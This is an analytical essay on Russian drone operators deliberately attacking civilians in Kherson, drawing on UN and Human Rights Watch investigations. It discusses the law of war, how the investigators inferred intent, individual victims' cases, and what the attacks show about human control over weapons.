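# Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson and the limits of human control over weapons

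## Kherson, the drones, and what it means to keep a human in the loop

Since mid-2024, Russian soldiers across the Dnipro River from the Ukrainian city of Kherson have used small camera drones to attack civilians there. Each drone sent live video to an operator, who flew it and decided whether to attack. Many proposals for governing military robots assume that such an operator will help to keep the use of force lawful, but in Kherson the operators watched civilians on the screen and chose them as targets.

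### The city and the river

Kherson lies in southern Ukraine, on the northern (right) bank of the Dnipro. About 280,000 people lived there when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Russian forces captured the city on 2 March and held it until November. Much of the public record of what followed is in *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine ("the Commission"), which the UN Human Rights Council set up in March 2022. The other long account is Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), for which its researchers interviewed survivors in the city. Both reports conclude that the attacks on civilians were deliberate.

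On 30 September 2022, while its troops still occupied the city of Kherson, Russia declared that it had annexed the whole of Kherson Province. On 11 November, a Ukrainian counteroffensive retook the city and the land around it on the right bank of the Dnipro, and the Russian army withdrew across the river. Russia kept its claim, and in June 2024 President Vladimir Putin was still calling the matter of the annexed provinces closed forever. By Russia's own account, the people its drone operators began to attack that summer were therefore living in Russia.

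The front line has hardly moved since. Russian units have shelled and bombed the city from positions a few kilometres to the south, on the left bank. Witnesses repeatedly mention two places close to the river, the city's Dniprovskyi district and the neighbouring suburb of Antonivka. Ukrainian soldiers have positions in both, as they do throughout Kherson, from which they fire at Russian forces and incoming drones. This matters legally because a drone operator looking down at Antonivka could expect to find some lawful targets there.

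Drones occasionally hit civilians in the province before the summer of 2024. Human Rights Watch dates the increase to June of that year and the Commission dates the systematic attacks to July, probably because they drew the line between scattered incidents and a pattern differently. The attacks grew more frequent in the autumn. By May 2025 the Commission had documented them along more than 100 kilometres of the right bank, and by October 2025 along more than 300, reaching into the neighbouring provinces of Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv. The Commission's October 2025 report to the UN General Assembly cites local authorities in the three provinces, who counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured in the attacks since July 2024.

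The one recent pause was a local ceasefire in October 2026 around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town across the river from Kherson, so that residents could leave. It ended overnight on 2 November. Three days later, The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) cited the regional governor's report of the first civilian killed in a Russian attack on the Kherson area since the truce.

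### What an operator can see and do

A short-range drone is a small, cheap, remotely piloted aircraft with a camera. Many of those over Kherson are quadcopters less than 40 centimetres across, which an operator can fly with a smartphone or a handheld controller. Human Rights Watch puts their usual range at 5 to 25 kilometres. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which verifies civilian casualties, puts the maximum at about 30 kilometres, limited by signal strength and roughly an hour of battery life. A year earlier, the maximum was closer to 10 kilometres. Russian positions are so close to the city that even the older models could reach its streets, and an hour of battery life gives an operator plenty of time to look before attacking.

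The Commission found that every type of short-range drone in the attacks it investigated carried a live-streaming camera, so the operator could see the ground as the drone passed over it. Not every short-range drone in the war has a camera. The monitors mention one-way models that follow a pre-programmed satellite-navigation route and transmit no picture. If such drones had done the killing in Kherson, we could learn little about human control from the case. Some models with cameras have first-person viewing (FPV) equipment, which shows the scene from the drone's own position, but journalists and officials often call any small attack drone an FPV, so the label doesn't reliably show what a given aircraft does.

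Live video also lets the operator follow someone. Tetiana Kravchuk, a lawyer from Antonivka, told Human Rights Watch that early on 30 October 2024 she was walking home after feeding a neighbour's dog when she heard a drone behind her. She tried to hide among the trees. The operator flew the drone around the tree, brought it to about four metres above her, and attacked, injuring her leg. In a case like this, the operator had to keep finding the target again, though witnesses naturally speak of the drone chasing them.

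An operator can also hover the drone over one spot, or land it and wait. Residents of Kherson saw drones sitting on rooftops, which saves the battery, before the operators sent them up to attack. Others learned that an attack could continue after the first explosion. *Deadly Drones* includes the account of a man in Kharkiv region who pretended to be dead after a munition injured him, because the drone was still overhead and he feared that the operator would drop another.

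Most of these attacks used two kinds of drone. A munition-dropping drone releases an explosive from above and can then fly back for another load. The Commission found that these made up most of the drones in the Kherson attacks up to May 2025, and that many were commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI and modified by Russian units. DJI has said that its products are not for military use and that it stopped doing business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. A one-way attack drone, which UN reports call a suicide drone, explodes when the operator flies it into the target. Witnesses and officials reported this kind more often as 2025 went on, particularly two Russian-made models, the VT-40 quadcopter and the fixed-wing Molniya.

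For the question of control, the two types of drone differ in how easily the operator can break off an attack. Someone flying a munition-dropping drone who notices that the figure below is a pensioner with a shopping bag can keep the munition and bring the aircraft home. Someone flying a one-way attack drone can also steer away until very late, but the aircraft is designed to be used up and its battery is running down. This probably creates some pressure to hit something, though this is a guess, since no operator has told investigators how these choices feel. Such pressure would in any case be a reason to pick another target or waste a cheap drone, not to attack the pensioner. An attack with either type requires the operator to decide, while watching live video, to release a munition or steer the drone into the target. This decision can be called operator confirmation.

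### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon system finds a target, somebody or something decides to attack it, and the weapon attacks. Campaigners and governments have spent more than a decade arguing about where in that cycle a person has to stand. The most familiar vocabulary comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning what its writers called killer robots. They sorted unmanned weapons into three groups:

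- **Human in the loop:** the robot can select targets, but it delivers force only on a human command.
- **Human on the loop:** the robot selects targets and delivers force by itself, while a human operator oversees it and can override what it does.
- **Human out of the loop:** the robot selects targets and delivers force with no human input or interaction.

In a review of the US Department of Defense's policy directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2013) matched the department's terms to their own. The directive's term for a human-on-the-loop weapon was "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and its term for an out-of-the-loop weapon was "autonomous weapon system", though the second term also covered supervised weapons.

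*Losing Humanity* counted remote-controlled drones among its robotic weapons, but they do not fit neatly into the first group, whose definition describes a machine that picks out a target and then waits for permission. According to the investigators, the operators of the Kherson drones picked the targets themselves, searching the streets and settling on a person before deciding to attack. Most people now use the phrase more broadly, so that a human is in the loop whenever a weapon attacks only after a person has chosen or approved that particular target, and Kherson is a very clear example of this. The drones are also far from being autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs.

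In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the phrase "human in the loop" is a simple way to express how people relate to increasingly automated processes, and that it is reassuring to find ourselves somewhere in or on the loop. But the three groups describe only where a person stands relative to the loop, not how much the person knows or what they are trying to do.

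Campaigners saw the first of these gaps early. In 2012 Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop, if that person's supervision was too limited to make a difference. A person who has two seconds to approve a machine's suggestion, on a screen that shows almost nothing, is only nominally in the loop. "Meaningful human control" became the name for a more demanding standard. Its content is contested and no treaty defines it, but the core requirement is that people have enough information, time and authority over a use of force to judge it and answer for it.

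The phrase belongs to the debate on autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but have struggled to agree on a definition. One way around that difficulty is to ask what kind of control people must keep. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) set out the demand of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition the organisation coordinated, for a treaty that would preserve meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it. The people who developed this standard were worried about machines taking the decision away from soldiers, and were not considering a soldier who can clearly see a woman walking home and decides to attack her.

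### The rules an operator must apply

The person who attacks has to follow the law of war, whatever the weapon. The main rules here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Both Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol.

The first is distinction, which Article 48 sets out. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against the military ones. Article 51 forbids targeting civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 52(2) limits attacks on objects to military objectives, roughly those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. These rules make a soldier crossing a yard in Antonivka a lawful target, but not the neighbour feeding chickens in the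 next yard.

Often the operator will not be sure whether the person on the screen is a civilian. Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat the person as one if there is doubt. Article 52(3) has a similar presumption for things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house or a school. In Kherson the uncertainty was sometimes real. *Deadly Drones* describes footage from the Ukrainian-held side of the region in which men in uniform, some of them armed, used unmarked vehicles that looked just like civilian ones. It criticises the practice as a breach of the defender's own duties, which include taking precautions under Article 58 to protect civilians from the effects of attack. It also concludes that one side's failure does not release the other from its obligations. Knowing that soldiers sometimes travel in ordinary cars gives an operator a reason to look harder at a particular car,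 but does not permit attacks on cars in general.

Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and it requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. How much checking is feasible depends on the weapon. A gun crew firing at map coordinates ten kilometres away may be unable to see what is there, and its duty to verify falls mostly on whoever supplied the coordinates. A drone operator has live video and can often take another minute to check, so the law requires more of the operator. The monitors similarly wrote that the drones' better visibility should, in principle, support more accurate checks on whether a target is military or civilian.

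If verification fails or comes too late, Article 57(2)(b) still requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as an ambulance does. For much of the history of warfare, attackers could in practice do this only before firing, because nobody can call back a shell. A drone operator can still do it after several minutes of pursuit, up to operator confirmation and, with a one-way attack drone, during part of the final approach. The operator needs no extra equipment or machine authorization to do so.

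A breach of these rules is not always a war crime. An operator who mistakes a farmer for a soldier after a careless glance has probably violated Article 57. But under Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, an attack that hits civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to hit civilians. A careless strike and a deliberate attack on a civilian may look identical from the ground, so telling them apart requires finding out what the operator saw.

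## How investigators established that the attacks were deliberate

Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram published hundreds of recordings from the drones. The Commission and Human Rights Watch could therefore see many of the images that operators had on their screens, although neither had an operator's own account of them. The investigators also found some of the people in the recordings.

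### Interviews, videos and posts

For its May 2025 paper, the Commission interviewed 91 people from the affected areas, including victims, witnesses, local officials, medical staff and aid workers. It examined over 300 public videos of attacks and more than 600 text posts on Telegram. It worked out where 124 of the videos were filmed by matching what they showed to known places. It also identified victims in the footage, interviewed them, and collected death certificates and medical reports.

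The October 2025 report draws on 226 interviews and over 500 videos, of which the Commission geolocated 247. We can't simply add these to the May figures, because the October count starts from the Commission's previous report to the General Assembly and so probably includes many of the same 91 people. Some of the interviews and videos also concern a separate subject, the deportation of civilians from occupied parts of Zaporizhzhia Province.

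Human Rights Watch worked on a smaller scale but explained more about how far it trusted each piece of evidence. Its researchers interviewed 59 people, 36 of them survivors or witnesses, mostly in Kherson in November 2024. They also analysed 83 drone videos from Telegram and photographs and videos from witnesses. They documented at least 45 strikes in Antonivka and Dniprovskyi that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately, and in eight cases they matched a witness's account to the drone's own footage. The evidence for most of the other strikes appears to be testimony, often with photographs of the damage.

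The researchers called a video "verified" only if they had confirmed its location, timeframe and context. They called it "analysed" if it seemed authentic but they could confirm only some of these. One verified video, posted on 9 October 2024, shows a munition landing beside two pedestrians in the Dniprovskyi district, and both fall and clutch their legs. The researchers identified the place and estimated from the shadows that the video was filmed around midday. The head of the city's military administration had separately reported that a drone injured two men in the legs in that district at about 1 p.m. the same day.

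### From the video to the operator's intent

Both inquiries infer the operator's state of mind from the footage in much the same way, though neither sets out the argument step by step.

The Commission judged that the videos could only have come from the original feed of the attacking drones, and many had on-screen displays that matched DJI models. Human Rights Watch confirmed the use of DJI drones in 27 attacks, partly by comparing the screen layouts with the manufacturer's published material. Unlike a bystander's video, which shows what happened to the victim, the drone's video shows what the operator was looking at. Somebody may have cropped or compressed a clip before posting it, and one clip that Human Rights Watch verified was a handheld recording of a computer screen. But these changes mostly remove detail, so if investigators can recognise a civilian in a degraded copy, the operator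 could probably do so in the original. The operator may also have had a better view of people whom investigators can't identify as civilians from the copy.

Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and in hundreds of videos the Commission found that the operators had a good view of people and vehicles that were visibly civilian. For people on foot, "visibly civilian" mainly means wearing civilian clothes and carrying no weapon. Appearance shows what information the operator had, but on its own it proves little about who somebody is, because a soldier can also wear civilian clothes. The evidence is stronger when the person is also doing something recognisable, as in a video from December 2024 that shows three people repairing a roof.

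Someone in civilian clothes might be standing next to a lawful target, so the investigators also looked for signs of soldiers. The Commission identified no military personnel or equipment at the time and place of the attacks it investigated for the May paper. In October it again reported no indication of a military presence at or near the targeted locations. Human Rights Watch recorded whether witnesses had seen Ukrainian soldiers or heard outgoing fire, and several had not. One woman whose husband died in an attack outside their apartment building did not know whether the military had been operating nearby.

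Residents' testimony that there were no military positions nearby is probably the weakest evidence that the attacks were deliberate. Residents don't know every position in their neighbourhood, and during a war they have good reason not to tell a foreign researcher where their own army is. However, a hidden position might explain a munition that missed its target, but not why an operator followed a pedestrian.

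Evidence that a drone pursued someone also helps to rule out an accident. A drone can crash because its operator has lost control of it, and *Killzone* (2025), an inquiry by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, discusses how to distinguish such crashes from intentional damage. Many survivors in Kherson described being followed. A 33-year-old man told the Commission that in January 2025 he saw a drone following him and hid under a tree. It stopped above him, and he jumped aside just before the explosive fell. The operator clearly had control of the drone and time to look at him.

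Operators could also learn about an area before any particular attack. The Commission found that drones often hovered over neighbourhoods for long periods, and it reasoned that this allowed operators to identify civilian targets. It also cited a February 2024 Russian media interview in which drone operators in Kherson Province said they observed all territories and destroyed what could hinder them. The interview supports the point about observation but little else, because it predates the systematic attacks and "what could hinder them" might refer to military targets.

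The captions posted with the videos are evidence of what people close to the operators thought the attacks were for, which the footage alone cannot provide. On 15 September 2024, according to the Commission, a channel posted a video of an explosive falling on a person in civilian clothes with the caption "Mission accomplished. Target hit." The video of the roof repairs was captioned "Everything that moves will be destroyed."

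It is less certain how close these people were to the operators. The Commission concluded that the channels appeared to belong to the units responsible or to people closely connected with them. Human Rights Watch could not confirm who ran any of the four main channels it used, although according to its own posts, one of them, "Habr", was run by a serving drone operator. The captions are also unreliable. One described a cyclist as a Ukrainian soldier whom the drone had "accurately eliminated", but she was a civilian and survived. A defence lawyer could use that caption to argue that the operator honestly mistook her for a soldier, and a prosecutor would play the video and reply that the channel was inventing an excuse.

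The last part of the argument is that the attacks were repeated. An operator might mistake one pensioner for a soldier, but it is much less plausible that operators made the same mistake in hundreds of attacks over many months, when the units or their supporters were publishing the results. If the operators had been trying to avoid civilians, somebody would presumably have noticed that they were repeatedly hitting them.

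### Deliberate or reckless

An attack is deliberate if the operator knows that the person on the screen is a civilian and targets them anyway, and reckless if the operator realises that the person may well be a civilian and attacks without checking. Human Rights Watch counts both as criminal intent for war crimes in general. But the Rome Statute offence of attacking civilians requires intention, so the difference could decide a case brought on that charge.

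Human Rights Watch argues that these drones let operators identify their targets so specifically that, when a strike hits civilians, it was deliberate. This goes too far as a general rule. A drone's precision is good evidence that the operator hit what they were aiming at, but it doesn't establish that they knew who the target was. An operator who has chased a pedestrian for several hundred metres in daylight almost certainly knows, but one who sees a van from above and behind may not.

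The organisation's researchers analysed 42 Telegram videos of attacks on vehicles, in addition to the cases they knew from interviews. In most of the videos, they could not determine conclusively whether civilians or the Ukrainian armed forces, who also drive civilian cars, were using the vehicle. The researchers had this difficulty even though they could replay the footage, so perhaps the drone operators could not tell either.

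The "red zone" posts announced that any moving vehicle in the marked areas would be a target. Human Rights Watch takes them as evidence of an intent to attack civilian vehicles whether or not the military was using them. An operator who follows such a rule can't be excused for mistaking a civilian car for a military one, because the rule is to attack regardless of who is inside. This seems closer to intention than to large-scale recklessness. Antonivka alone had 4,570 residents in May 2024, and someone who decides to attack every car there knows that many will have civilians in them and has decided to attack those too. A court trying one operator for attacking one car would still need evidence that this operator was following the rule.

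The evidence of deliberate attack is strongest for people on foot or on bicycles and for marked ambulances, and weaker for an unmarked car whose occupants nobody has identified. Human Rights Watch left two cases out of its count of attacks on civilians. In one video, a man takes an assault rifle from a car and aims it at the drone. In the other, a man in civilian clothes wears body armour in a colour that Ukrainian soldiers use. Some of the published footage may therefore show lawful attacks.

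### The crimes they found

The Commission's basic finding is that the attacks amounted to the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians. A prosecutor would have to show that the attack was intentional, that the target was a civilian taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the attack was connected with an armed conflict. Nobody has to be hurt, so a drone operator who misses may still be guilty. In October the Commission repeated the finding for a wider area and also found the war crime of attacking civilian objects, such as houses.

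In its May paper, the Commission also found that publishing footage of civilians being killed or injured was another war crime, outrages upon personal dignity. This crime consists of humiliating or degrading people, or otherwise violating their dignity, so severely that the act would generally count as an outrage. On that reading, someone who posted the videos could be guilty even if they had not flown a drone.

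Spreading terror is harder to prove. Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The fear people felt in Kherson doesn't prove that purpose, since lawful attacks frighten people too, and Human Rights Watch notes that recklessness is not enough either. Both inquiries had to infer the purpose. Human Rights Watch relied on the Milošević judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which allows a court to infer such intent from the nature, manner, timing and duration of the violence. Human Rights Watch found "an apparent strategy" of terror. The Commission was firmer, and it had some unusually direct evidence. One channel described itself with the words "We instil fear in the Kherson direction".

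The word "primary" may still be hard to defend in court. In October the Commission concluded that terror was the primary purpose of the attacks, and also that the attacks were part of a policy of driving civilians out. Both conclusions can hold if the attackers used fear to make civilians leave the riverbank, but a defence lawyer would then ask whether the primary purpose was terror or displacement.

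A killing is murder as a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, an organisational policy is behind that attack, and the killer knows that the killing is part of it. The Commission found the attacks widespread because of the number of victims and the area affected, which by May 2025 included the city of Kherson and 16 other localities. It also found them systematic because operators had regularly used the same methods for over ten months. The case for a policy depends mostly on evidence about the units and the command above them. Human Rights Watch more cautiously described "apparent crimes against humanity", including murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury.

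In May 2025 the Commission wrote that Russian forces "may have committed" the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, and in October it concluded that they had. Forcible transfer means driving people out of an area where they are lawfully present, by expulsion or other coercion, without a reason that international law permits. Fear of violence can be enough to count as coercion, even if soldiers don't physically remove anyone.

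The Commission doesn't say explicitly what was decisive, but much of its new evidence was about why people could no longer stay. Operators had repeatedly attacked the same houses and set them on fire, then attacked the people who came to put the fires out. They had also hit electricity, gas and water installations. Residents who had at first stayed despite the danger said that losing their homes finally made them leave. The evidence now came from three provinces, where various units under a unified command were using the same methods.

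It is harder to say how many people left because of the drones in particular. Human Rights Watch cites city figures showing that Antonivka's population fell by about half between May and December 2024, to 2,300. Some who left also mentioned artillery, or the lack of heating and electricity, which drone attacks had worsened but not always caused. Human Rights Watch did not include forcible transfer among the crimes it found. The Commission acknowledged that drones and artillery together had caused some of the destruction.

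### What 2026 added

The Commission has worked mostly on other subjects in 2026. In its March report, it dealt with the deportation of children, unfair trials and violence inside the Russian army, and did not return to the drone attacks. For the part on the army, it interviewed 85 deserters from the Russian forces, 61 of whom had experienced, witnessed or known of commanders' violence against their own men, including shootings and beatings for refusing to join assaults. Some drone operators in Kherson may have faced similar threats, but the deserters' accounts are mainly about soldiers sent on assaults at the front, so they are poor evidence for this. They do show that investigators can get testimony from inside the Russian forces.

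In October 2026 the Commission reported on attacks against Ukraine's power and heating systems. According to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (2026), it again found that the attacks were intentional, based on what the commanders who ordered them knew about civilians' need for heating in winter and on official Russian declarations about further attacks. In Kherson the investigators could start with more direct evidence, the drone operator's view of the target.

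The UN's human rights monitors have recorded more harm from short-range drones across Ukraine. United Nations in Ukraine's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (2026) summarises their report for December 2025 to May 2026, which documents 1,272 civilians killed and 6,871 injured by all weapons, 40 per cent more than a year earlier. Long-range missiles and drones caused the most casualties. Near the front, the main cause in May was short-range drones, which killed 64 civilians and injured 539, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* gives the monitors' figures for July, when short-range drones killed 111 civilians and wounded 710, the most in any month since the full-scale invasion began. These figures are national and do not show what operators intended,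 but they give no reason to think that the problem ended when the Commission turned to other subjects.

### What the published footage leaves out

The Telegram channels published videos of attacks when the recording survived and somebody thought the audience would enjoy it. If an operator followed a woman down the street, saw her shopping bag and flew away, there was nothing to post. Nobody outside the Russian forces knows how often that happened. Even a resident who saw a drone leave could not tell whether the operator had recognised a civilian or the drone was running out of battery.

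Human Rights Watch selected videos that seemed to come from Kherson and did not study attacks on distinct military targets. It reports that the vast majority of the posted videos it analysed involved attacks on civilians or on civilian objects such as parked cars. Because of this selection, the finding does not show what proportion of all Russian drone attacks hit civilians. It is also hard to reconcile with the organisation's uncertainty about who was using most of the vehicles.

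The legal findings don't depend on that proportion. One deliberate attack on a civilian is a war crime even if the same operator spared others. Scale does matter for crimes against humanity, but there are casualty figures that don't rely on what the channels chose to show. Ukraine's Prosecutor General, whom the Commission cites, counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson Province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reports that UN monitors, who verify casualties themselves, attributed 179 deaths and 1,481 injuries in Kherson region to Russian short-range drones from February 2022 to April 2025. The two counts cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but they are of a similar size.

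The lack of records of operators holding back would matter more if the question were how well human operators in general apply the rule of distinction. Answering that would require a record of every flight, including those on which the operator saw someone and did not attack. Human Rights Watch recommends that armed forces keep such flight logs and let investigators see them. Neither Kherson inquiry had Russian logs, so neither could check whether a particular strike had a military target that nobody on the ground knew about.

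### Russia's response and its allegations against Ukraine

Russian officials have generally denied that their forces target civilians in Ukraine, but they gave neither inquiry an account of these attacks. Russia does not recognise the Commission and answered none of its questions about the drones. It had left 35 written requests for access, information and meetings unanswered by October 2025 and, according to the Commission, 39 by March 2026. Human Rights Watch sent the Russian government a summary of its findings with questions in April 2025 and followed up in May, but had received no reply when it finished its report. Russia's failure to reply is not an admission, but it was in the best position to supply an innocent explanation for any strike that had one.

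Russia has also accused Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones on the other side of the river. For its May paper, the Commission examined allegations by the Russian Foreign Ministry and others of such attacks in Kherson Province, but could not corroborate them without information or access. For its October report, it wrote to the Russian authorities, reviewed online material and, when it could do so safely, interviewed people who had left the occupied areas. None of them had directly witnessed a drone attack on a civilian target. The Commission decided that it did not have enough evidence for a conclusion either way.

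Some evidence is consistent with Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones have also attacked civilians. Human Rights Watch examined posts by Vladimir Saldo, the Russian-installed governor of the occupied part of the province, about Ukrainian attacks on civilian vehicles. It could not verify the images or safely interview anyone involved, but in at least one post the damage to a vehicle looked consistent with the drone attacks it had documented in Kherson. UN monitors verified 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Ukrinform reports that 89 per cent of them resulted from Russian attacks in Ukrainian-held territory. That leaves about 340 people, many of them presumably in Russian-occupied areas, but the figures do not show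 whether anyone targeted them deliberately.

More recently, Russian officials said that a Ukrainian drone strike killed civilians at the start of 2026 in Khorly, a village on the occupied coast of Kherson Province. The Commission did not discuss this accusation in its March 2026 report. To test it as the inquiries tested the claims from Kherson, an investigator would need to visit the site, speak freely to survivors and see the drone's footage.

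## A cyclist followed and attacked on 28 September 2024

Anastasia Pavlenko, the cyclist whom a Telegram caption wrongly called a soldier, was a 23-year-old mother of two who lived in Antonivka and worked at a coffee shop in Kherson. Her case is unusually well documented because Human Rights Watch had her account and two verified videos made from the drone's footage, which together show roughly what the operator saw and when.

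On 28 September 2024 Pavlenko was cycling to an appointment along the main road from Antonivka to Kherson when she saw a drone take off from a roof and come after her. A drone had also followed her the day before, while she was walking, but she escaped unharmed. This time the operator followed her for nearly 300 metres. In the longer of the two videos, the camera points straight down at her, and she swerves as the drone follows her for at least 13 seconds. About 50 metres before the underpass at the Antonivka bridge, a munition explodes a couple of metres to her left. She keeps cycling towards the underpass, and the video ends a few seconds later.

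The explosion injured her in the neck, the left leg and below a rib. She reached the underpass covered in blood and riding on flat tyres. Ukrainian soldiers at a checkpoint there gave her first aid, and doctors in the neighbouring Mykolaiv region operated on her broken leg. Surgeons could not remove a piece of metal from her neck because of its position. Two months later it was still there, and she had not gone back to Kherson.

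### About a minute

Neither Pavlenko nor Human Rights Watch says how long the pursuit lasted. If she rode at 15 to 20 km/h, a normal speed on an ordinary bicycle, 300 metres would have taken roughly 54 to 72 seconds. This estimate does not come from either inquiry. Pavlenko was frightened and may have ridden faster, although swerving would have slowed her progress. Even at 25 km/h she would have needed about 43 seconds. The 13 seconds of footage therefore cover perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the pursuit.

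The operator probably made the first decision, to select her, before she knew the drone was there. If its camera was running on the roof, the operator may have watched her approach from the side, which usually shows more of a person than a view from directly above. Another drone crew could also have pointed her out, or the operator might have taken off for another reason and noticed her during the flight. The footage shows none of this. At this stage the operator could have broken off without losing anything, by leaving the drone on the roof or flying it elsewhere.

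Once the drone was following her, the operator could look at her for longer. But a camera pointing straight down shows a head, shoulders and handlebars, and would probably show a rifle slung across someone's back, but not a face or a pistol under a jacket. Human Rights Watch mentions no weapon or military equipment in its description of the video. The operator had to treat her as a civilian in case of doubt, so they needed some sign that she was a soldier, and the published footage shows none.

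The operator kept following her as she swerved. Her swerving showed that she had noticed the drone and was trying to get away, but it didn't show who she was, since a soldier and a coffee-shop worker would both try to escape. The operator could have turned back at any point in these seconds.

The operator's last decision was to release the munition. They may have done it then because Pavlenko was about to reach the underpass, where they would lose sight of her. At the speeds assumed above, she was 9 to 12 seconds from cover. If the operator still had doubts, this was a reason to let her go. The operator could have stopped the attack at any point before the release, since the drone could have kept its munition and the link was evidently working, as the video continues after the explosion.

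### Other people on foot and on bicycles

Human Rights Watch interviewed three people who were injured while walking or cycling in Antonivka, including Pavlenko and Andrii Loukin, a 22-year-old car mechanic. Loukin was cycling home from work in late September 2024 when he heard a drone chasing him. Its munition wounded him in the hand, chest and leg and punctured both his tyres. He said the drone then hovered over him for several minutes before leaving, so it was evidently not short of battery.

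The video from the Dniprovskyi district on 9 October 2024 shows a drone flying towards two male pedestrians who appear to be unarmed civilians. A cyclist, also in civilian clothes, is passing them when the munition falls and lands about a metre from one of the men. An operator who wanted to avoid hurting a bystander could have waited a few seconds for the cyclist to pass.

After both men collapse, the drone hovers above them for 15 seconds and then flies away. This shows that the operator still had a working link and a view of the men, and was in no hurry to leave. It doesn't prove malice, since an operator who believed the men were soldiers might also have stayed to check the result. The caption includes a warning to civilians to be careful and leave the area if possible, but the channels reposted this standard message for months, so it is little evidence of what anyone thought of these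 two men.

A third video, posted on 18 November 2024, begins with a drone hovering over two people in civilian clothes on a small road in Antonivka. They see it and run. The operator follows them for a few metres and releases a munition, and one of them falls, stretches out an arm and stops moving. This pursuit was much shorter than the pursuit of Pavlenko, but the clip does not show how long the operator had been watching the two people beforehand.

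The same problem affects cases known only from witnesses. A woman from the village of Poniativka told the Commission that in September 2024 she was walking home with her 54-year-old husband when she heard a drone. It was already above them and dropped its munition immediately. Both were injured, and her husband bled to death before an ambulance could reach them. She could only describe the attack from when she heard the drone, so her account doesn't show how long the operator had been watching. The operator may have followed the couple for some time or attacked within seconds of finding them. We can't assume that every operator had a minute before attacking, as the one who attacked Pavlenko did.

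In other cases, the victim's activity should have helped the operator recognise a civilian. A 47-year-old woman from Antonivka was walking her dog in January 2025 when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, but explosives landed on either side of her, leaving her with concussion and shrapnel wounds. Seeing someone walk a dog down a suburban street gives an operator a reason to hold back, even though a soldier can own a dog.

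### The vegetable seller

On 4 August 2026 a 52-year-old man named Yurii was setting up a stall beside his van at a market in the north-east of Kherson when a drone came in low. According to the Kyiv Independent's *'It started flying right at me'* (2026), he tried to show that he had vegetables, but the drone flew at him anyway. The Kherson police, who published a video of the attack, said it was a first-person view drone. It exploded as he dived behind the van, and he survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds.

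The video is good evidence of the pursuit. Unlike the Pavlenko footage, it shows the drone itself, so it came from a camera other than the one the operator was using. Reuters matched the buildings, road layout and vegetation to satellite and archive images of the place, according to its report in The Nightly, *Ukraine says Russian drone attacked vegetable seller after horrific video emerges*. It could not independently confirm the date or establish where the video came from. The date is based on statements by the Ukrainian police and foreign minister.

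This account of what the operator saw is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. Yurii's wife ran off when the drone arrived, and the operator used it to follow him around the van. ZMINA's *Russian "human safari"* (2026) quotes him as saying that the drone even ducked under his umbrella. At that distance, the operator could hardly have missed the tomatoes, cucumbers and aubergines Yurii had laid out.

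Reports differ on how long the chase lasted. The regional governor said about a minute, according to KP.UA's *Продавець овочів, на якого “полював” російський дрон у Херсоні, розповів про пережите*, while The Standard's *Ukrainian man survives drone hunt in Kherson market after 40 second chase* puts it at nearly 40 seconds. Both figures are close to the estimate for Pavlenko. Since this was a one-way attack drone, the operator could also have steered away until very late in the attack.

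Unlike Pavlenko, Yurii had a chance to try to tell the operator who he was, and he held heads of garlic up to the camera. The operator may not have understood the gesture. In his hospital interview, Yurii denied that he had been filming the drone instead of running away, so some people who saw the video had apparently mistaken the garlic for a phone. Even if he had been filming, he would still have been a civilian market trader.

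*Сигналізував, що продаю овочі* (Журавльов, 2026) reports that Russian pro-war channels later tried to justify the attack by alleging that Yurii sold "dual-use goods" at the market and passed them to the Ukrainian army. They did not explain how vegetables were dual-use. Even if he had sold tomatoes to soldiers, he would not have been a lawful target, because a civilian who sells food to an army is not taking a direct part in the fighting. By making the allegation, the channels also effectively conceded that he was a trader.

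Yurii's case drew worldwide attention because the footage was so clear. A Kherson police spokesman told the Kyiv Independent that such scenes had occurred daily for two years, though cameras rarely recorded them in this detail. Two days after the attack, RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones* listed a mechanic cycling to work among the drone operators' recent targets.

### What the operator had, and what the video leaves out

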